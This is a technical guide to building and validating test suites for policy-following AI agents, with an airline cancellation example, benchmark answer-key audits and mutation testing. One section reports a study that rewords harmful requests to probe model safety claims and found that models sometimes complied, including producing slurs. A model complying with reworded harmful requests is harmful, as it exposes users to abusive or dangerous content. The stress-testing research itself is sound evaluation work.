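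The expected result should accept everything the policy allows. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) corrected a τ-bench task whose answer key accepted a new booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free ones, although the policy allowed both. The expected result also shouldn't demand more than the policy does. The cancellation policy doesn't require the agent to explain a refusal, so the tester shouldn't fail an agent for giving no reason. She should still record any reason it gives, because the reason can show that the agent reached the right outcome by misreading the policy, as when it tells Marta that insurance doesn't cover the flu.

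#### Simulated travellers

A test needs only a single message if the agent can decide straight away. To test longer conversations, benchmarks such as τ-bench give a language model written instructions and have it play the customer.

These instructions need more detail than a message does, because the agent may ask about anything in the record. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions in τ-bench and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked enough detail. In one example, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one.

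A simulated traveller can also change the situation during the conversation. If the traveller in test 00011 never mentions her flu, the situation becomes 00010 and the agent is right to refuse, but the suite records a failure. The same omission in test 10011 goes unnoticed because the agent should refuse either way. The tester therefore has to check the transcript as well as the instructions. *τ²-Bench*, a successor to τ-bench, reduced this problem by tying the simulated user to the environment, which keeps the user's actions consistent with what is possible there.

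### Checking that the case is valid

A program can do the first check. It computes F, H, B and I from the record and the clock and compares them with the row.

It can also check that the records are consistent. The return flight must come after the outbound one, the name in the message must match the booking, and the flight that Marta wants to cancel must be in the future. Such errors have appeared in published benchmarks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page from a project that compares AI agents, lists wrong passenger details and past dates that make the requested action impossible among the faults in τ-bench's airline tasks.

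#### One reason for each refusal

If the expected result is a refusal, the tester should give the agent only one reason to refuse. The six MC/DC tests already avoid travellers who have flown and also have no ground for cancelling.

The agent might refuse for a reason outside the five conditions. If the clock in Marta's case were set to 17 May, for example, it might refuse because her return flight had already left. The simplest safeguard is to change the outbound flight from "flown" to "open" and leave everything else the same, except for any dates that conflict with the clock. In Marta's case, the outbound date has to move to a day after 12 May. This produces test 00011, where the agent should cancel. If a good agent refuses to cancel there too, something else in the records is probably blocking the cancellation.

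Refusal tests can also go wrong in the opposite way, when the request meets every condition. The access-control system in *Structured Decomposition* repairs these tests with a rule that makes one condition fail. The repaired test has exactly one reason for refusal, so it may be better than tests that never needed repair. If the policy works by prohibition, the system instead builds a request that triggers the prohibition.

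Tests that should grant access have a different problem because they must meet every condition at once. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, an earlier version of the system, the generated code passed 98.9% of the refusal tests that a language model wrote but only 82.2% of the grant tests. With tests written by fixed rules, the figures were 97.1% and 62.1%. The developers attribute the failures mostly to the tests rather than the code. The later version reads the conditions in the code and adds any that a grant test lacks. Of the policies whose code compiled, about 95% passed their grant test and 99% passed their refusal test. The later version also accepted fewer policies, so the repair may not account for the whole improvement.

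A serious weakness of the repairs is that they take their conditions from the generated code. If the code omits the policy's condition "during business hours", no repair will add a test outside business hours. A tester should instead repair cases against the rule model, which she has already compared with the policy.

For the cancellation policy, breaking one condition may not be enough either. Suppose a model writes a case for row 00010, an insured traveller who has changed her mind, but gives her a business-class ticket. Removing her insurance wouldn't make the agent refuse. Marking the first leg as flown would, but the case would then test the exception instead of the covered reason. The repair should restore the values in the intended row, here by changing the ticket to economy.

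#### A second reader

The last check is to have a person or a different language model recover the row from the finished case. This reader gets the message, the records, the clock and the list of conditions, but not the row or the expected result, and writes down five digits. The reader should be able to answer "can't tell", because missing information is a common fault.

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks that test decisions under written rules and found several faults that a second reader would notice. One case in LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, asks about an amount of tax but leaves out the tax rates. A question in ConditionalQA, which covers policy documents, asks who can accompany a worker to a meeting "other than a colleague and her trade union representative", but the answer key lists both of them.

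Some faults are easier to find by comparing cases. In PolicyGuardBench, a system reads a summary of an agent's actions and judges whether they violate a policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records in the benchmark with identical inputs but different expected answers. One version of the test set has 60 such groups, so any system that always gives the same answer to the same input will be marked wrong at least 61 times. Their audit doesn't establish which answers are right, since the summaries may have left out the detail that separated the cases.

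A tester can search for such conflicts with a few lines of code. In the cancellation suite, the pair most likely to conflict is 00011 and 00010. They differ only in the traveller's reason, so they become identical if the writer leaves it out.

People can also do all of this by hand. For *SOP-Bench* (2025), Amazon's benchmark of industrial procedures, experts wrote the original procedures, checked the data for logical consistency and ran the tool code, although a language model helped design the data. This is thorough but slow, while the second reader's task is small enough for a tester to include in every case.

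### Stating the rules twice, in prose and in code

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates most of these steps. It states every constraint twice, in prose for the agent and in code for the program that grades the agent. Constraints can stand alone, be joined by "and" or "or", or form a chain that the agent must check in order. These types can be nested, so the cancellation policy would fit this format.

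Li and colleagues create test cases by varying which constraints hold. For example, an agent may schedule a driving test only if the user is old enough, is eligible for the test and has asked for a valid time slot. One case meets all three constraints, another violates only the time slot constraint, and a third violates only the eligibility constraint. Each refusal therefore has one reason, as MC/DC requires. A language model writes the data for each case, and the code determines the right outcome.

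The code then grades the agent in three ways:

1. It checks whether the constraints held each time the agent carried out an action.
2. It compares the final database with the one that the code would have produced.
3. It checks whether the agent made the required verifications first, because an agent can guess the right decision without looking anything up.

The first version had 663 tasks in five domains, including a bank, a library and a motor vehicle office. The latest, *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has over 900 verified test cases in seven domains, with 167 tools. Many strong models of the time passed only 30% to 50% of the cases, but these scores are now out of date.

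This approach removes most hand labelling, which is a major source of error. In *SOPBench*, the code is the original and the prose describes it, so the researchers can rewrite the prose if the two disagree. An airline's tester doesn't have this advantage, because the airline's official policy is the prose and she has to show that her code matches it.

The wording of the prose also affects the scores. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models the SOPBench constraints as pseudo-code, a simplified programming notation. This never significantly hurt performance, and it raised scores by up to 16 points where models did badly with the official prose. Pseudo-code may be easier for models to follow, or the prose may be unclear in places. Either way, some failures on the original benchmark depended on how the rules were written.

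An oracle written as code can also produce the right answer through faulty logic. Xiao and Cai give an example from DeonticBench, which supplies reference programs for legal questions. A taxpayer, Alice, should receive a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father. The program counts her father twice and omits Alice, so the total is still $4,000. A tester who compared only the totals would approve the program, which would give wrong answers for other families. For the cancellation policy, running the code on all 32 situations and comparing the results with the reviewed table would expose this kind of error.

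### Choosing an oracle that fits the claim

The cancellation policy has only two outcomes, so it is fairly clear what counts as a failure. It is less clear when the text is a set of claims about how a model behaves. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tests claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A system card is an AI company's description of a model's behaviour, risks and test results. The paper's method, LEST, links each claim to requests from SORRY-Bench, an existing set of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

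Three researchers reviewed 178 statements that a program had extracted on self-harm, violence and bias:

| Claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety claims among the 178 statements | 56 |
| Testable by sending prompts to the model | 29 |
| Testable, and exercised by at least one SORRY-Bench request | 17 |
| Testable, with refusal as a suitable oracle | 11 |
| Suitable for refusal, and exercised by at least one request | 9 |
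| Contradicted by at least one confirmed failure | 6 |

Of the 27 claims that prompts can't test, 18 concern internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders can't reproduce. Another six describe a component, such as a safety filter, in isolation. No prompt could settle whether the remaining three are true.

The benchmark did not test 12 of the 29 testable claims, even though the researchers had chosen requests on the same three subjects. A suite can therefore contain dozens of requests about violence without testing a particular claim about violence. Similarly, an airline's suite could contain many cancellation requests but none from a customer with insurance.

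#### Why refusal is sometimes the wrong test

One claim is that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". A model that complies with a harmful request has behaved as this claim predicts, so an oracle that treats compliance as a failure would get the result backwards. Other claims are about whether an answer is accurate or supportive, and a refusal gives little information about either.

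The researchers therefore asked whether compliance would be evidence against each claim. They found this hard to judge. Their agreement was 0.91 on whether a statement was a claim but only 0.46 on whether refusal was a suitable oracle, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

This judgement can determine whether a response counts as a counterexample. The system card reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes declines to answer questions in a test of bias even when it has enough information, and adds that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues count a list of ethnic slurs, which the model produced for a different kind of request, as a counterexample. The list is clearly a bad response, but a reader could reasonably read the quoted claim as applying only to the bias test, in which case the list doesn't contradict it.

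#### From 312 apparent failures to 19

Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 original requests. Moshood and colleagues then automatically reworded the requests into 1,836 new prompts, for example by replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing whole sentences or changing the ethnic group mentioned. Three judge models labelled each response, and the majority label was final. In 312 cases, a model had refused the original request but appeared to comply with the reworded one.

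Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these, or 6%, as real compliance. In 159 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so the model had no reason to refuse. In another 65, the reviewers found the intent unclear or couldn't agree on it. The remaining 88 prompts kept their harmful intent, but the model didn't really comply with most of them.

Invalid cases were much more common among the apparent failures than in the suite as a whole. In a sample of 150 reworded prompts, 89% had kept the harmful intent, compared with 28% of the 312 apparent failures. This is expected because a well-behaved model answers a request that has become harmless, and the suite records that answer as a failure. Even if a tester checks a random sample of her cases and finds nearly all of them valid, most of the cases that the agent fails may be invalid, so she should check every failed case before reporting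 it.

The 6 contradicted claims also rest on little evidence. According to the paper's breakdown by model and subject, four concern self-harm and come from a single response by Claude Opus 4.8. A fifth comes from one response about slurs. A report that counts contradicted claims should therefore also give the number of separate failures behind them.

Moshood and colleagues call the rewording "mutation", but it changes the requests and leaves the claims as they are. Much like the circumstances in the previous section, the rewording tests whether a model behaves consistently, not whether the suite would detect a fault in the policy or the system.

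### Checking the database, the reply and the log

An agent can go wrong in what it does, in what it tells the traveller, or in how it reaches its decision. No single check covers all three. In Marta's case, where the agent should refuse, the checks would give these results:

| What the agent does | Database | Reply | Action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the booking, promises to cancel, changes nothing | looks right | **wrong** | looks right |
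| Cancels the booking but tells Marta that it can't | **wrong** | looks right | **wrong** |
| Refuses without opening the booking | looks right | looks right | **wrong** |

Comparing the final database with the expected one takes little computation and gives the same result every time. *𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, grades tasks involving a bank's documents this way, regardless of how convincing the conversation sounds. But the check is weak when the agent should refuse a request, because the correct final database is then the same as the starting one. An agent that never does anything would pass three of the six MC/DC tests and 19 of the 32 situations.

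Some benchmarks therefore also check the reply. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), τ²-bench counts a task as a success only if the database is right and certain statements about the conversation are true. If the policy tells agents to look up the booking first, the test needs to check the log to catch the third agent in the table. If the policy regulates only the outcome, test 00011 is a better way to catch an agent that refuses by habit.

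A judge model can evaluate replies in any wording, but its false alarms can outnumber the real failures. In the LEST study, people decided that 94 of the 312 flagged responses weren't real compliance. Those 94 were fewer than 3% of all the responses to reworded prompts, but five times the number of confirmed failures. A small error rate in the judge matters more as the agent gets better.

Judges probably do better with narrow questions. A judge asked "Did the agent follow the policy?" has to interpret the policy and read the record, while a judge asked "Does the reply tell the traveller that her booking is or will be cancelled?" needs only the reply, and the expected answer already comes from the rule model.

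Human reviewers can handle the cases that neither method settles, such as a reply that half promises a cancellation, but they aren't a perfect standard. The three LEST reviewers had an agreement score of only 0.56 when they validated the apparent failures. A practical arrangement is to have a program check the database in every case, a judge read every reply, and people review all reported failures and a sample of passes. The sample is necessary because reviewing only reported failures can't reveal those the judge missed, a limitation that Moshood and colleagues acknowledge in their own study.

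#### Testing the oracle

The tester should also try the oracle on responses whose correct verdict she already knows. Xiao and Cai did this with TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office tasks. In one task, the agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Replies that gave the right cost but the wrong answer about the budget still received full credit. In WorkArena++, another workplace benchmark, a task allows at most one hour between appointments, but the grading program allows up to 24, so it accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap.

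For Marta's case, four invented responses would be enough: a correct refusal, a cancellation, a promise to cancel that leaves the booking unchanged, and an empty reply. The oracle should accept only the correct refusal.

A second implementation of the oracle can find subtler mistakes. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used programs to label policy violations in old τ-bench conversations, but an audit showed that the labels didn't match the policy text. For instance, one program counted a customer as naming a booking only if she gave its six-character code, although customers usually describe the trip instead. It also failed to match "New York" with the airport code JFK. Implementing every rule again from the policy text revealed another error. The first program had matched the agent's actions to the wrong results because most of the conversations reused the same identification numbers.

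### Errors in published answer keys

Such errors can seriously distort a widely used benchmark. Princeton HAL excludes 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because of problems with the grading or the task description. Some answer keys require flight cancellations that the policy forbids.

One of these errors closely matches the running example. The airline's policy grants a refund to insured customers who cancel for health or weather reasons. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the answer key for task 44 expects the agent to cancel insured flights for customers who have other reasons. On that task, the agent that never checks the reason would pass, and one that follows the policy would fail.

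Cuadron and colleagues estimate that mistakes of this kind limited scores to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. They corrected the answer keys, added missing details to the customers' instructions and tested three models again:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

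GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The models are out of date, but the change in order shows that a faulty answer key doesn't lower every score equally. Part of the improvement may come from the clearer instructions, since the researchers changed the key and the instructions at the same time. Sierra has since adopted corrections from outside audits, including one by Amazon, in its own version of the benchmark.

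When the key and the policy disagree, either may need to change. Under τ-bench's retail policy, customers can exchange an item only for a different version of the same product. Cuadron and colleagues corrected a key that exchanged an item for an identical one. In a similar case, where a customer receives a broken chair, Choi and colleagues kept the key and added an exception for defective items to the policy, because they wanted to study whether agents can learn what an incomplete policy was meant to require. Both solutions are reasonable, and for a real company only the policy's owner can choose between them.

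Sometimes the policy supports more than one answer. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined two domains of τ²-bench and found that tasks with ambiguous rules lowered different models' scores in different ways and made every model less consistent from one run to the next. Cao recommends auditing the policy before writing an answer key, which is why it helps to settle what "if" and "unless" mean before deriving any tests.

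Errors in the scoring program can distort results even more than errors in the answer key. One LegalBench task asks for an amount of tax, and the program deletes the decimal point before reading the answer, so it reads $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Xiao and Cai fixed this and another fault that denied credit whenever the right answer was zero. When they rescored the same answers from three models, the number accepted for each model rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

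Errors of this size are easy to spot, since a capable model shouldn't fail nine simple cases in ten. Smaller errors can go unnoticed for longer. In RuleArena, a benchmark that includes tax calculations, the reference program ignored an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero, which made 27 of the 300 expected answers wrong. Correcting them reduced the gap between two of the models from 14 cases to four.

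If the tester corrects an expected result or the scoring program after the suite has run, she can grade the stored responses again. But she has to run the case again if she changes the message, the records or the policy, because the agent's stored response was based on the old version.

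## Planting faults in the policy to see whether the suite notices

A suite can miss an obvious fault even if all its test cases are valid. The tester can look for such gaps with mutation testing, which involves making mutants of the policy, each with one small fault, and counting how many the suite detects.

She can plant faults in two ways. One is to change the rule model and calculate every test's outcome under the faulty rules. No agent is involved, so this takes less than a second and the result depends only on the suite. The other is to change the policy text in a live agent's prompt and run the suite on that agent. This also exercises the messages, the records and the oracle, but it takes many conversations, and the agent may not react to the change. It makes sense to do the calculation first.

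### Mutants of a prose policy

A mutation operator is a rule for making mutants. These six suit policies written in prose:

| Operator | Example in the cancellation policy | Requests with a wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an exception | Leave out "unless any part of the trip has been flown" | 13 of the 32 situations |
| Swap "and" and "or" | "has insurance **or** is cancelling because of illness or bad weather" | 2 situations |
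| Delete a ground | Leave out the 24-hour ground | 3 situations |
| Narrow an exception's scope | Apply "unless" only to the insurance ground | 12 situations |
| Shift a threshold | "in the last 48 hours" | bookings 24 to 48 hours old, if no other ground applies and the traveller hasn't flown |
| Reverse priority | Let any ground override the exception | 13 situations |

Someone editing the policy could make any of these mistakes, and so could a language model that extracts rules from it.

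Mutating a policy instead of a program goes back at least to Martin and Xie's *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (2007), which uses XACML, a standard language for access rules. Its 11 mutation operators include making a rule apply to every request or to none, turning "permit" into "deny", and changing how the policy resolves conflicts between rules. *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) uses 14 operators, which include removing a rule, reordering rules, and adding or removing a "not".

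Xu and colleagues also explain that to kill a mutant, a test must reach the changed part of the policy, make that part give a different result than the original would, and carry the difference through to the final decision. Tests often fail at the last step. When the insurance "and" becomes "or", the insurance ground gives a different result whenever exactly one of its two conditions is true, as happens in four of the six pairwise tests from the previous sections. But in three of them the traveller has flown, and in the fourth she can cancel on two other grounds, so the changed policy still reaches the right decision in all four.

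### Four faulty cancellation policies

The MC/DC suite and the pairwise suite both have six tests. Four of the mutants show how differently they perform:

| Fault | MC/DC suite | Pairwise suite |
|---|---|---|
| Exception deleted | 10011 kills it | 11001 and 10101 kill it |
| Insurance "and" becomes "or" | 00001 and 00010 kill it | survives |
| 24-hour ground deleted | 01001 kills it | survives |
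| "Unless" limited to the insurance ground | survives | 11001 and 10101 kill it |

The mutation score is therefore 75% for the MC/DC suite and 50% for the pairwise suite.

The MC/DC suite kills a mutant that is wrong in only two situations but misses one that is wrong in 12. The only traveller in the suite who has flown is insured and ill, and the exception still works for her. The tester can list the situations in which the surviving mutant and the original policy give different answers, then add one to the suite. One such situation is 11000, a traveller who booked within the last 24 hours, has already flown the first leg, and has no other ground for cancelling. Adding it brings the suite to seven tests, which together kill all four mutants.

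Some tools for ordinary programs automate this step with a language model. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes one that puts the surviving mutants in the prompt and asks the model for tests that kill them. A policy tester may not need a model to find the situation, since comparing two columns of 32 outcomes is enough. A model is more useful for writing the traveller's message afterwards.

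The tester could also have chosen her original six tests better. Twelve six-test suites satisfy the strict form of MC/DC, and eight of them kill all four mutants. Those eight suites test the exception with a recent or business-class booking instead of an insured traveller with the flu. MC/DC does not rank the 12 suites, so mutation testing is useful for choosing among them.

Running all 32 situations kills every mutant that changes the logic of the five conditions. Catching a shifted threshold still requires tests at the boundary, so the rule model has to store the exact age of the booking, not just whether H is true.

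### Mutants that change nothing

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, change the policy's wording but not its outcomes. Suppose someone limits the business-class ground to bookings made more than 24 hours ago. A traveller with a newer business-class booking can still cancel under the 24-hour ground, so the outcome is the same in every situation. No test can kill this mutant, so the tester has to leave it out of the score. If the tester added it to the four mutants above, even a suite of all 32 situations would score only 80%.

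Mutants can also duplicate each other. In the cancellation policy, reversing priority has the same effect as deleting the exception. Either way, the agent cancels whenever a ground holds and refuses otherwise, since the default is to refuse. Counting both would give that fault twice the weight of the others.

No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant for ordinary programs, but in a rule model with true-or-false conditions, the tester can identify them by comparing each mutant's outcomes with the original's in every situation. Twenty conditions give about a million situations, which a computer can check quickly, and a logic solver can handle larger models.

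Equivalent mutants may also reveal a problem in the policy. Martin and Xie found that one of their test policies contained two identical parts, so removing the rule from one of them changed nothing. They also point out that reversing a rule's effect should always change some decision unless the rule is unreachable, and an unreachable rule strongly suggests a mistake in the policy.

### Does a high score mean a good suite?

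Mutation testing relies on two assumptions, which *Test vs Mutant* (2026) uses to justify changing only one line of a program at a time. The competent programmer hypothesis is that people write programs that are nearly right, so their mistakes are small. The coupling effect is that tests which catch small faults also catch larger ones.

Evidence from ordinary programs suggests that the mutation score is a useful proxy for detecting real faults. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, cite a 2014 study by Just and colleagues for this finding and say that earlier work by Andrews and colleagues supports it.

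Both assumptions are less certain for agents that follow a prose policy. The proof of the coupling effect for decision tables doesn't cover policies in which several grounds lead to the same outcome. The competent programmer hypothesis is about people who write rules, and it may be reasonable for the airline's policy team. But an agent that cancels a booking because the traveller is angry hasn't necessarily misread the policy, and no small change to the text describes its mistake. Policy mutants therefore represent errors in writing, extracting or interpreting the rules better than an agent's giving in to pressure.

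Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a formula for agents. If a suite has a mutation score of at least τ, the probability that it detects a real regression that changes the agent's behaviour by δ is at least

**τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))**

where δ₀ depends on the average effect of a single mutation. For a suite that scores 80% and a regression with δ equal to δ₀, this guarantees a detection probability of about 51%. However, the theorem assumes the coupling effect, so it can't be evidence for it. A tester would also need to estimate δ₀ before she could use the formula.

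#### Two more faults reverse the ranking

The score also depends heavily on which mutants the tester includes. Here are two more small faults in the cancellation policy:

- The exception applies to the 24-hour and insurance grounds but not to business class.
- The requirement for a covered reason applies to all three grounds, so travellers can cancel only because of illness or bad weather.

The original MC/DC suite misses both faults. Its only test with a traveller who has flown uses an economy ticket, which hides the first fault. It misses the second because the traveller has a covered reason in every test that should end in a cancellation. The pairwise suite catches both. Over all six faults, the MC/DC suite therefore scores 50% and the pairwise suite 67%, which reverses their ranking.

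Both are faults in how the conditions are grouped, the type that Weyuker and colleagues found hardest to catch. They are also plausible misreadings of a long sentence, so the tester should have an operator for each. Adding 11000 doesn't help with either, but two substitutions do:

1. Use 11100 instead of 11000. This traveller has flown and has both a recent booking and a business-class ticket, so the test fails if either ground escapes the exception.
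2. Use 01010 instead of 01001. This traveller is insured and has changed her mind about a booking she made this morning. The test still isolates the 24-hour condition, because it differs from 00010 only in H.

The suite now kills all six mutants and still has seven tests, or eight with the one for a booking exactly 24 hours old. It would miss other mutants, such as an agent that accepts the 24-hour ground only from insured travellers, because the traveller in 01010 is insured.

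#### Scores for each type of fault

Because the total depends on the mix of mutants, a report should list the operators and give a result for each. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2024) propose a "group-wise" score in *MILE* for a similar reason. Their framework mutates the worked examples in a prompt, which could matter to an airline that shows its agent past decisions. Six operators put wrong or meaningless labels on examples, cut inputs short, shuffle the examples, repeat them, or insert examples from another task.

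The group-wise score is the average number of mutant types that a test case in the suite kills. Wei and colleagues found that their mutation scores were strongly related to the quality of the test sets, but they created the poor sets themselves by sampling unevenly from the classes. The models they used were also small, at about seven billion parameters, and are now old.

The group-wise score is a poor fit for a suite in which each test isolates one condition. On the original four faults, both suites score 17%, because 4 of each suite's 24 combinations of a test and a mutant result in a kill. But the MC/DC suite kills three types of fault and the pairwise suite kills only two. Listing the types that survive is simpler and more informative.

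### Results for access-control policies

Martin and Xie tested their method on 11 access-control policies, some of them from a real system for managing digital documents. They made 906 mutants and compared three ways of choosing requests:

| Requests | Average rule coverage | Average share of mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random requests per policy | 89% | 47% |
| A smaller selection of these with the same coverage | 89% | 38% |
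| Requests that a tool generated by comparing versions of the policy | 99% | 59% |

Even requests that covered nearly every rule missed about 40% of the mutants. Faults in how the policy resolved conflicts between rules were the hardest to detect. The requests killed fewer than 11% of those mutants, but at least 90% of the mutants that reversed a rule's effect.

The conflict figure may be too low because the researchers divided by all mutants, including equivalent ones. Changing how a policy resolves conflicts produces an equivalent mutant if the policy's rules never conflict. A tool for finding equivalent mutants flagged fewer than 1%, but it couldn't analyse every feature of the policy language. In the cancellation policy, the exception conflicts with a ground in 13 situations, so a suite that includes one of them can easily detect the same kind of fault.

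Xu and colleagues report that in one later set of experiments on such policies, MC/DC killed between 97.7% and 100% of mutants, while covering each rule killed only 50% to 63.6%. More recent work found policies on which the scores fell as low as 50% for MC/DC and 26% for rule coverage. Xu and colleagues show that each method always catches some types of fault, never catches others, and catches the rest only under some policy structures. A high score on one policy therefore may not carry over to another, but calculating a new score for a rule model takes almost no work.

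### Changing the policy of a live agent

To plant a fault in a live agent, the tester changes the policy text in the agent's prompt but keeps the expected results from the original policy. If the suite is good, the agent should fail at least one test it passed before. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, deleted the 24-hour cancellation rule from an airline agent's policy, but the generated suite had no scenario that covered the rule.

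A live mutant can survive even when the suite contains the right test. Suppose the tester deletes the exception and the agent still refuses to cancel a partly flown trip in test 10011. The calculation has already shown that this test can reveal the fault, so the agent probably didn't follow the changed text. It may have relied on training data about other airlines. The oracle may also be wrong, for example if it accepts a refusal under any policy. *Mubric* (2026) addresses faulty oracles by planting defects in responses rather than in the policy, using 201 operators, and building grading rubrics from the results.

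The limit on business-class bookings makes no logical difference, but the extra words might lead an agent to refuse a recent business-class booking. That would be a real failure, caused by a weakness in the agent rather than a gap in the suite.

Bhardwaj's operators for prompts mix these two purposes. They replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, insert irrelevant text, or remove an instruction. A good agent should behave the same after a synonym replacement or a reordering, but differently after an instruction is removed. Only removing an instruction reliably plants a fault in the policy, so the tester should report the results of that operator separately.

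Because agents vary from run to run, Bhardwaj counts a mutant as killed only if there is statistical evidence of a change in the test's verdict, its pass rate, or the distribution of the agent's outputs. The last criterion is too broad for judging a policy suite. For example, an agent that looks up the booking twice before reaching the right decision has changed its behaviour without breaking the cancellation policy.

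#### Faults in workflows with several agents

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran the largest of these experiments on live agents. They used ten workflows in which several agents share a job. In one, a triage agent passes airline customers to an agent that answers questions or to one that changes seats. Each workflow specifies which agents can pass on a conversation and which tools each agent may and must not use.

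Fourteen mutation operators changed these specifications, for instance by removing a handoff, connecting an agent to the wrong tool, lifting a restriction, or deleting an agent's instructions. The researchers ran 1,084 mutants, repeating each test three times and taking a majority vote, and judged them by several criteria. The coordination criterion counts a mutant as killed if the agents use different tools or handoffs than in the original workflow, or if their attempts to use restricted tools change. The safety criterion counts a mutant as killed only if an agent succeeds in using a tool that the original workflow forbids.

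| Suite | Coordination | Safety | Removed restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick checks | 0.717 | 0.559 | 0.280 |
| One or two tasks per agent | 0.560 | 0.503 | 0.200 |
| Random 10% of the full suite | 0.488 | 0.401 | 0.190 |
| Full suite | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

(The last column uses a third criterion, which counts changes in the task's outcome or in the order of steps.)

The full suite scores 1.000 by definition, so its perfect scores aren't evidence that it works well. Its tests come from the same list of agents, tools, handoffs and restrictions that the operators change. Kahani and Bagherzadeh also counted a mutant as killable only if a test for the changed part could kill it, and the full suite contains all of those tests. They present its score as an upper bound.

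The suites also differ in size. For the airline workflow, the full suite has 13 tests, the task suite has five and the random suite has about one. Some of the gap may be due to the number of tests, and the study doesn't compare the full suite with an equally large alternative.

In this experiment, removing a restriction didn't give the agent permission to use the tool. No forbidden call could occur, so the low scores for removed restrictions don't show that the suites missed agents gaining access to forbidden tools. A different operator turned a restriction into a permission, and the three smaller suites killed between 49% and 62% of those mutants under the same criterion. Those rates are still low, but they are a better estimate of how often these suites would detect a dangerous change.

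The scores may even be too high, because the researchers compared each mutant with the original workflow. An airline testing its agent usually has no correct version to compare it with. If the agent takes unusual steps, the tester has to decide from the expected result and the log whether those steps break the policy.

The safety results do support adding tests of what an agent must not do. Of the 403 tests in the full suite, 248 check restrictions, while the task suite contains only tasks that agents are allowed to do. CiRA's test designers also tended to neglect negative cases.

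The experiment also shows that comparing specifications alone can miss changes in how agents behave. For 174 mutants, the researchers made a tool malfunction, or swapped or deleted agents' instructions, without changing the formal list of permissions and handoffs. A comparison of the specifications would have classed all 174 as equivalent to the original, but the agents coordinated differently in 124 of them.

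### Checking an extracted policy

Mutants can also test the checks on the rule model itself. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns prose access policies into a graph of permissions, prohibitions and other rules. An automatic verifier then looks for missing rules, conflicts, duplicates and similar errors. To test the verifier, the researchers damaged the finished graphs in eight ways, such as deleting a permission or turning it into a prohibition.

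On two of the four document collections, the verifier initially missed every permission that the researchers had invented, because its tests came from the policy's sentences and none of them mentioned those permissions. The researchers then required every permission and prohibition to cite a source sentence. With this check in place everywhere, the verifier caught 915 of 918 mutants, or 99.7%. The source links in an airline's rule model serve the same purpose.

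But the researchers had designed those eight operators to match the verifier's own checks, so they made four more from mistakes their extraction system had made. The verifier caught at least 96.7% of the mutants from each of three new operators, but only 11 of 120 (9.2%) from the fourth. The fourth turns a permission for one part of a record into a permission for the whole record. For example, someone who should have access only to a patient's identification number also gets access to the patient's password. The faulty rule has a source sentence, is well formed and conflicts with nothing.

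The verifier caught nearly all the simple faults its designers thought of but missed about nine in ten faults of a type that occurs in practice, which is a clear warning about the coupling effect. A simple additional check, which looks for a more specific item in the source sentence, caught 114 of the 120 faults but also flagged 2.3% to 5.3% of correct permissions for review.

An airline's tester can do the same by collecting mistakes from earlier extractions and customer complaints, and turning each into an operator. One obvious operator would drop the covered-reason condition from the insurance ground, because Policy-to-Tests extracted conditions poorly.

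Habib and colleagues also report that the verifier caught 99.3% of the faults that wrongly restricted access, but only 37.7% of the plausible-looking ones that could broaden it. Of the six faults in the cancellation policy, four make the agent cancel when it should refuse, and two make it refuse when it should cancel. The airline loses money from the first kind and the traveller from the second, so the tester should score each kind separately.

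## Running the suite on a system whose answers vary

Most of the guarantees so far assume that an agent always answers the same request the same way. Live agents' answers vary, so each test has a probability of passing. An agent that correctly refuses to cancel Marta's half-flown trip nine times out of ten will usually pass test 10011 but wrongly cancel for one such traveller in ten.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, doesn't stop its answers from varying. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks. They ran each agent on the whole benchmark ten times, and each agent's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Scores at temperature 0 were no steadier. In one example at that setting, two runs began with the same 93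 tokens (words or parts of words). The run that continued "Let me search" searched a single file and failed the task, while the one that continued "Let me check" searched a whole directory and solved it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance. An airline's tester should use the settings that travellers will get.

### How often chance kills a mutant

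Suppose the agent gets every test right 90% of the time, and the tester runs each test three times and takes the majority as the verdict. The verdict is wrong if the agent errs in at least two of the three runs, which has a probability of

**3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028**

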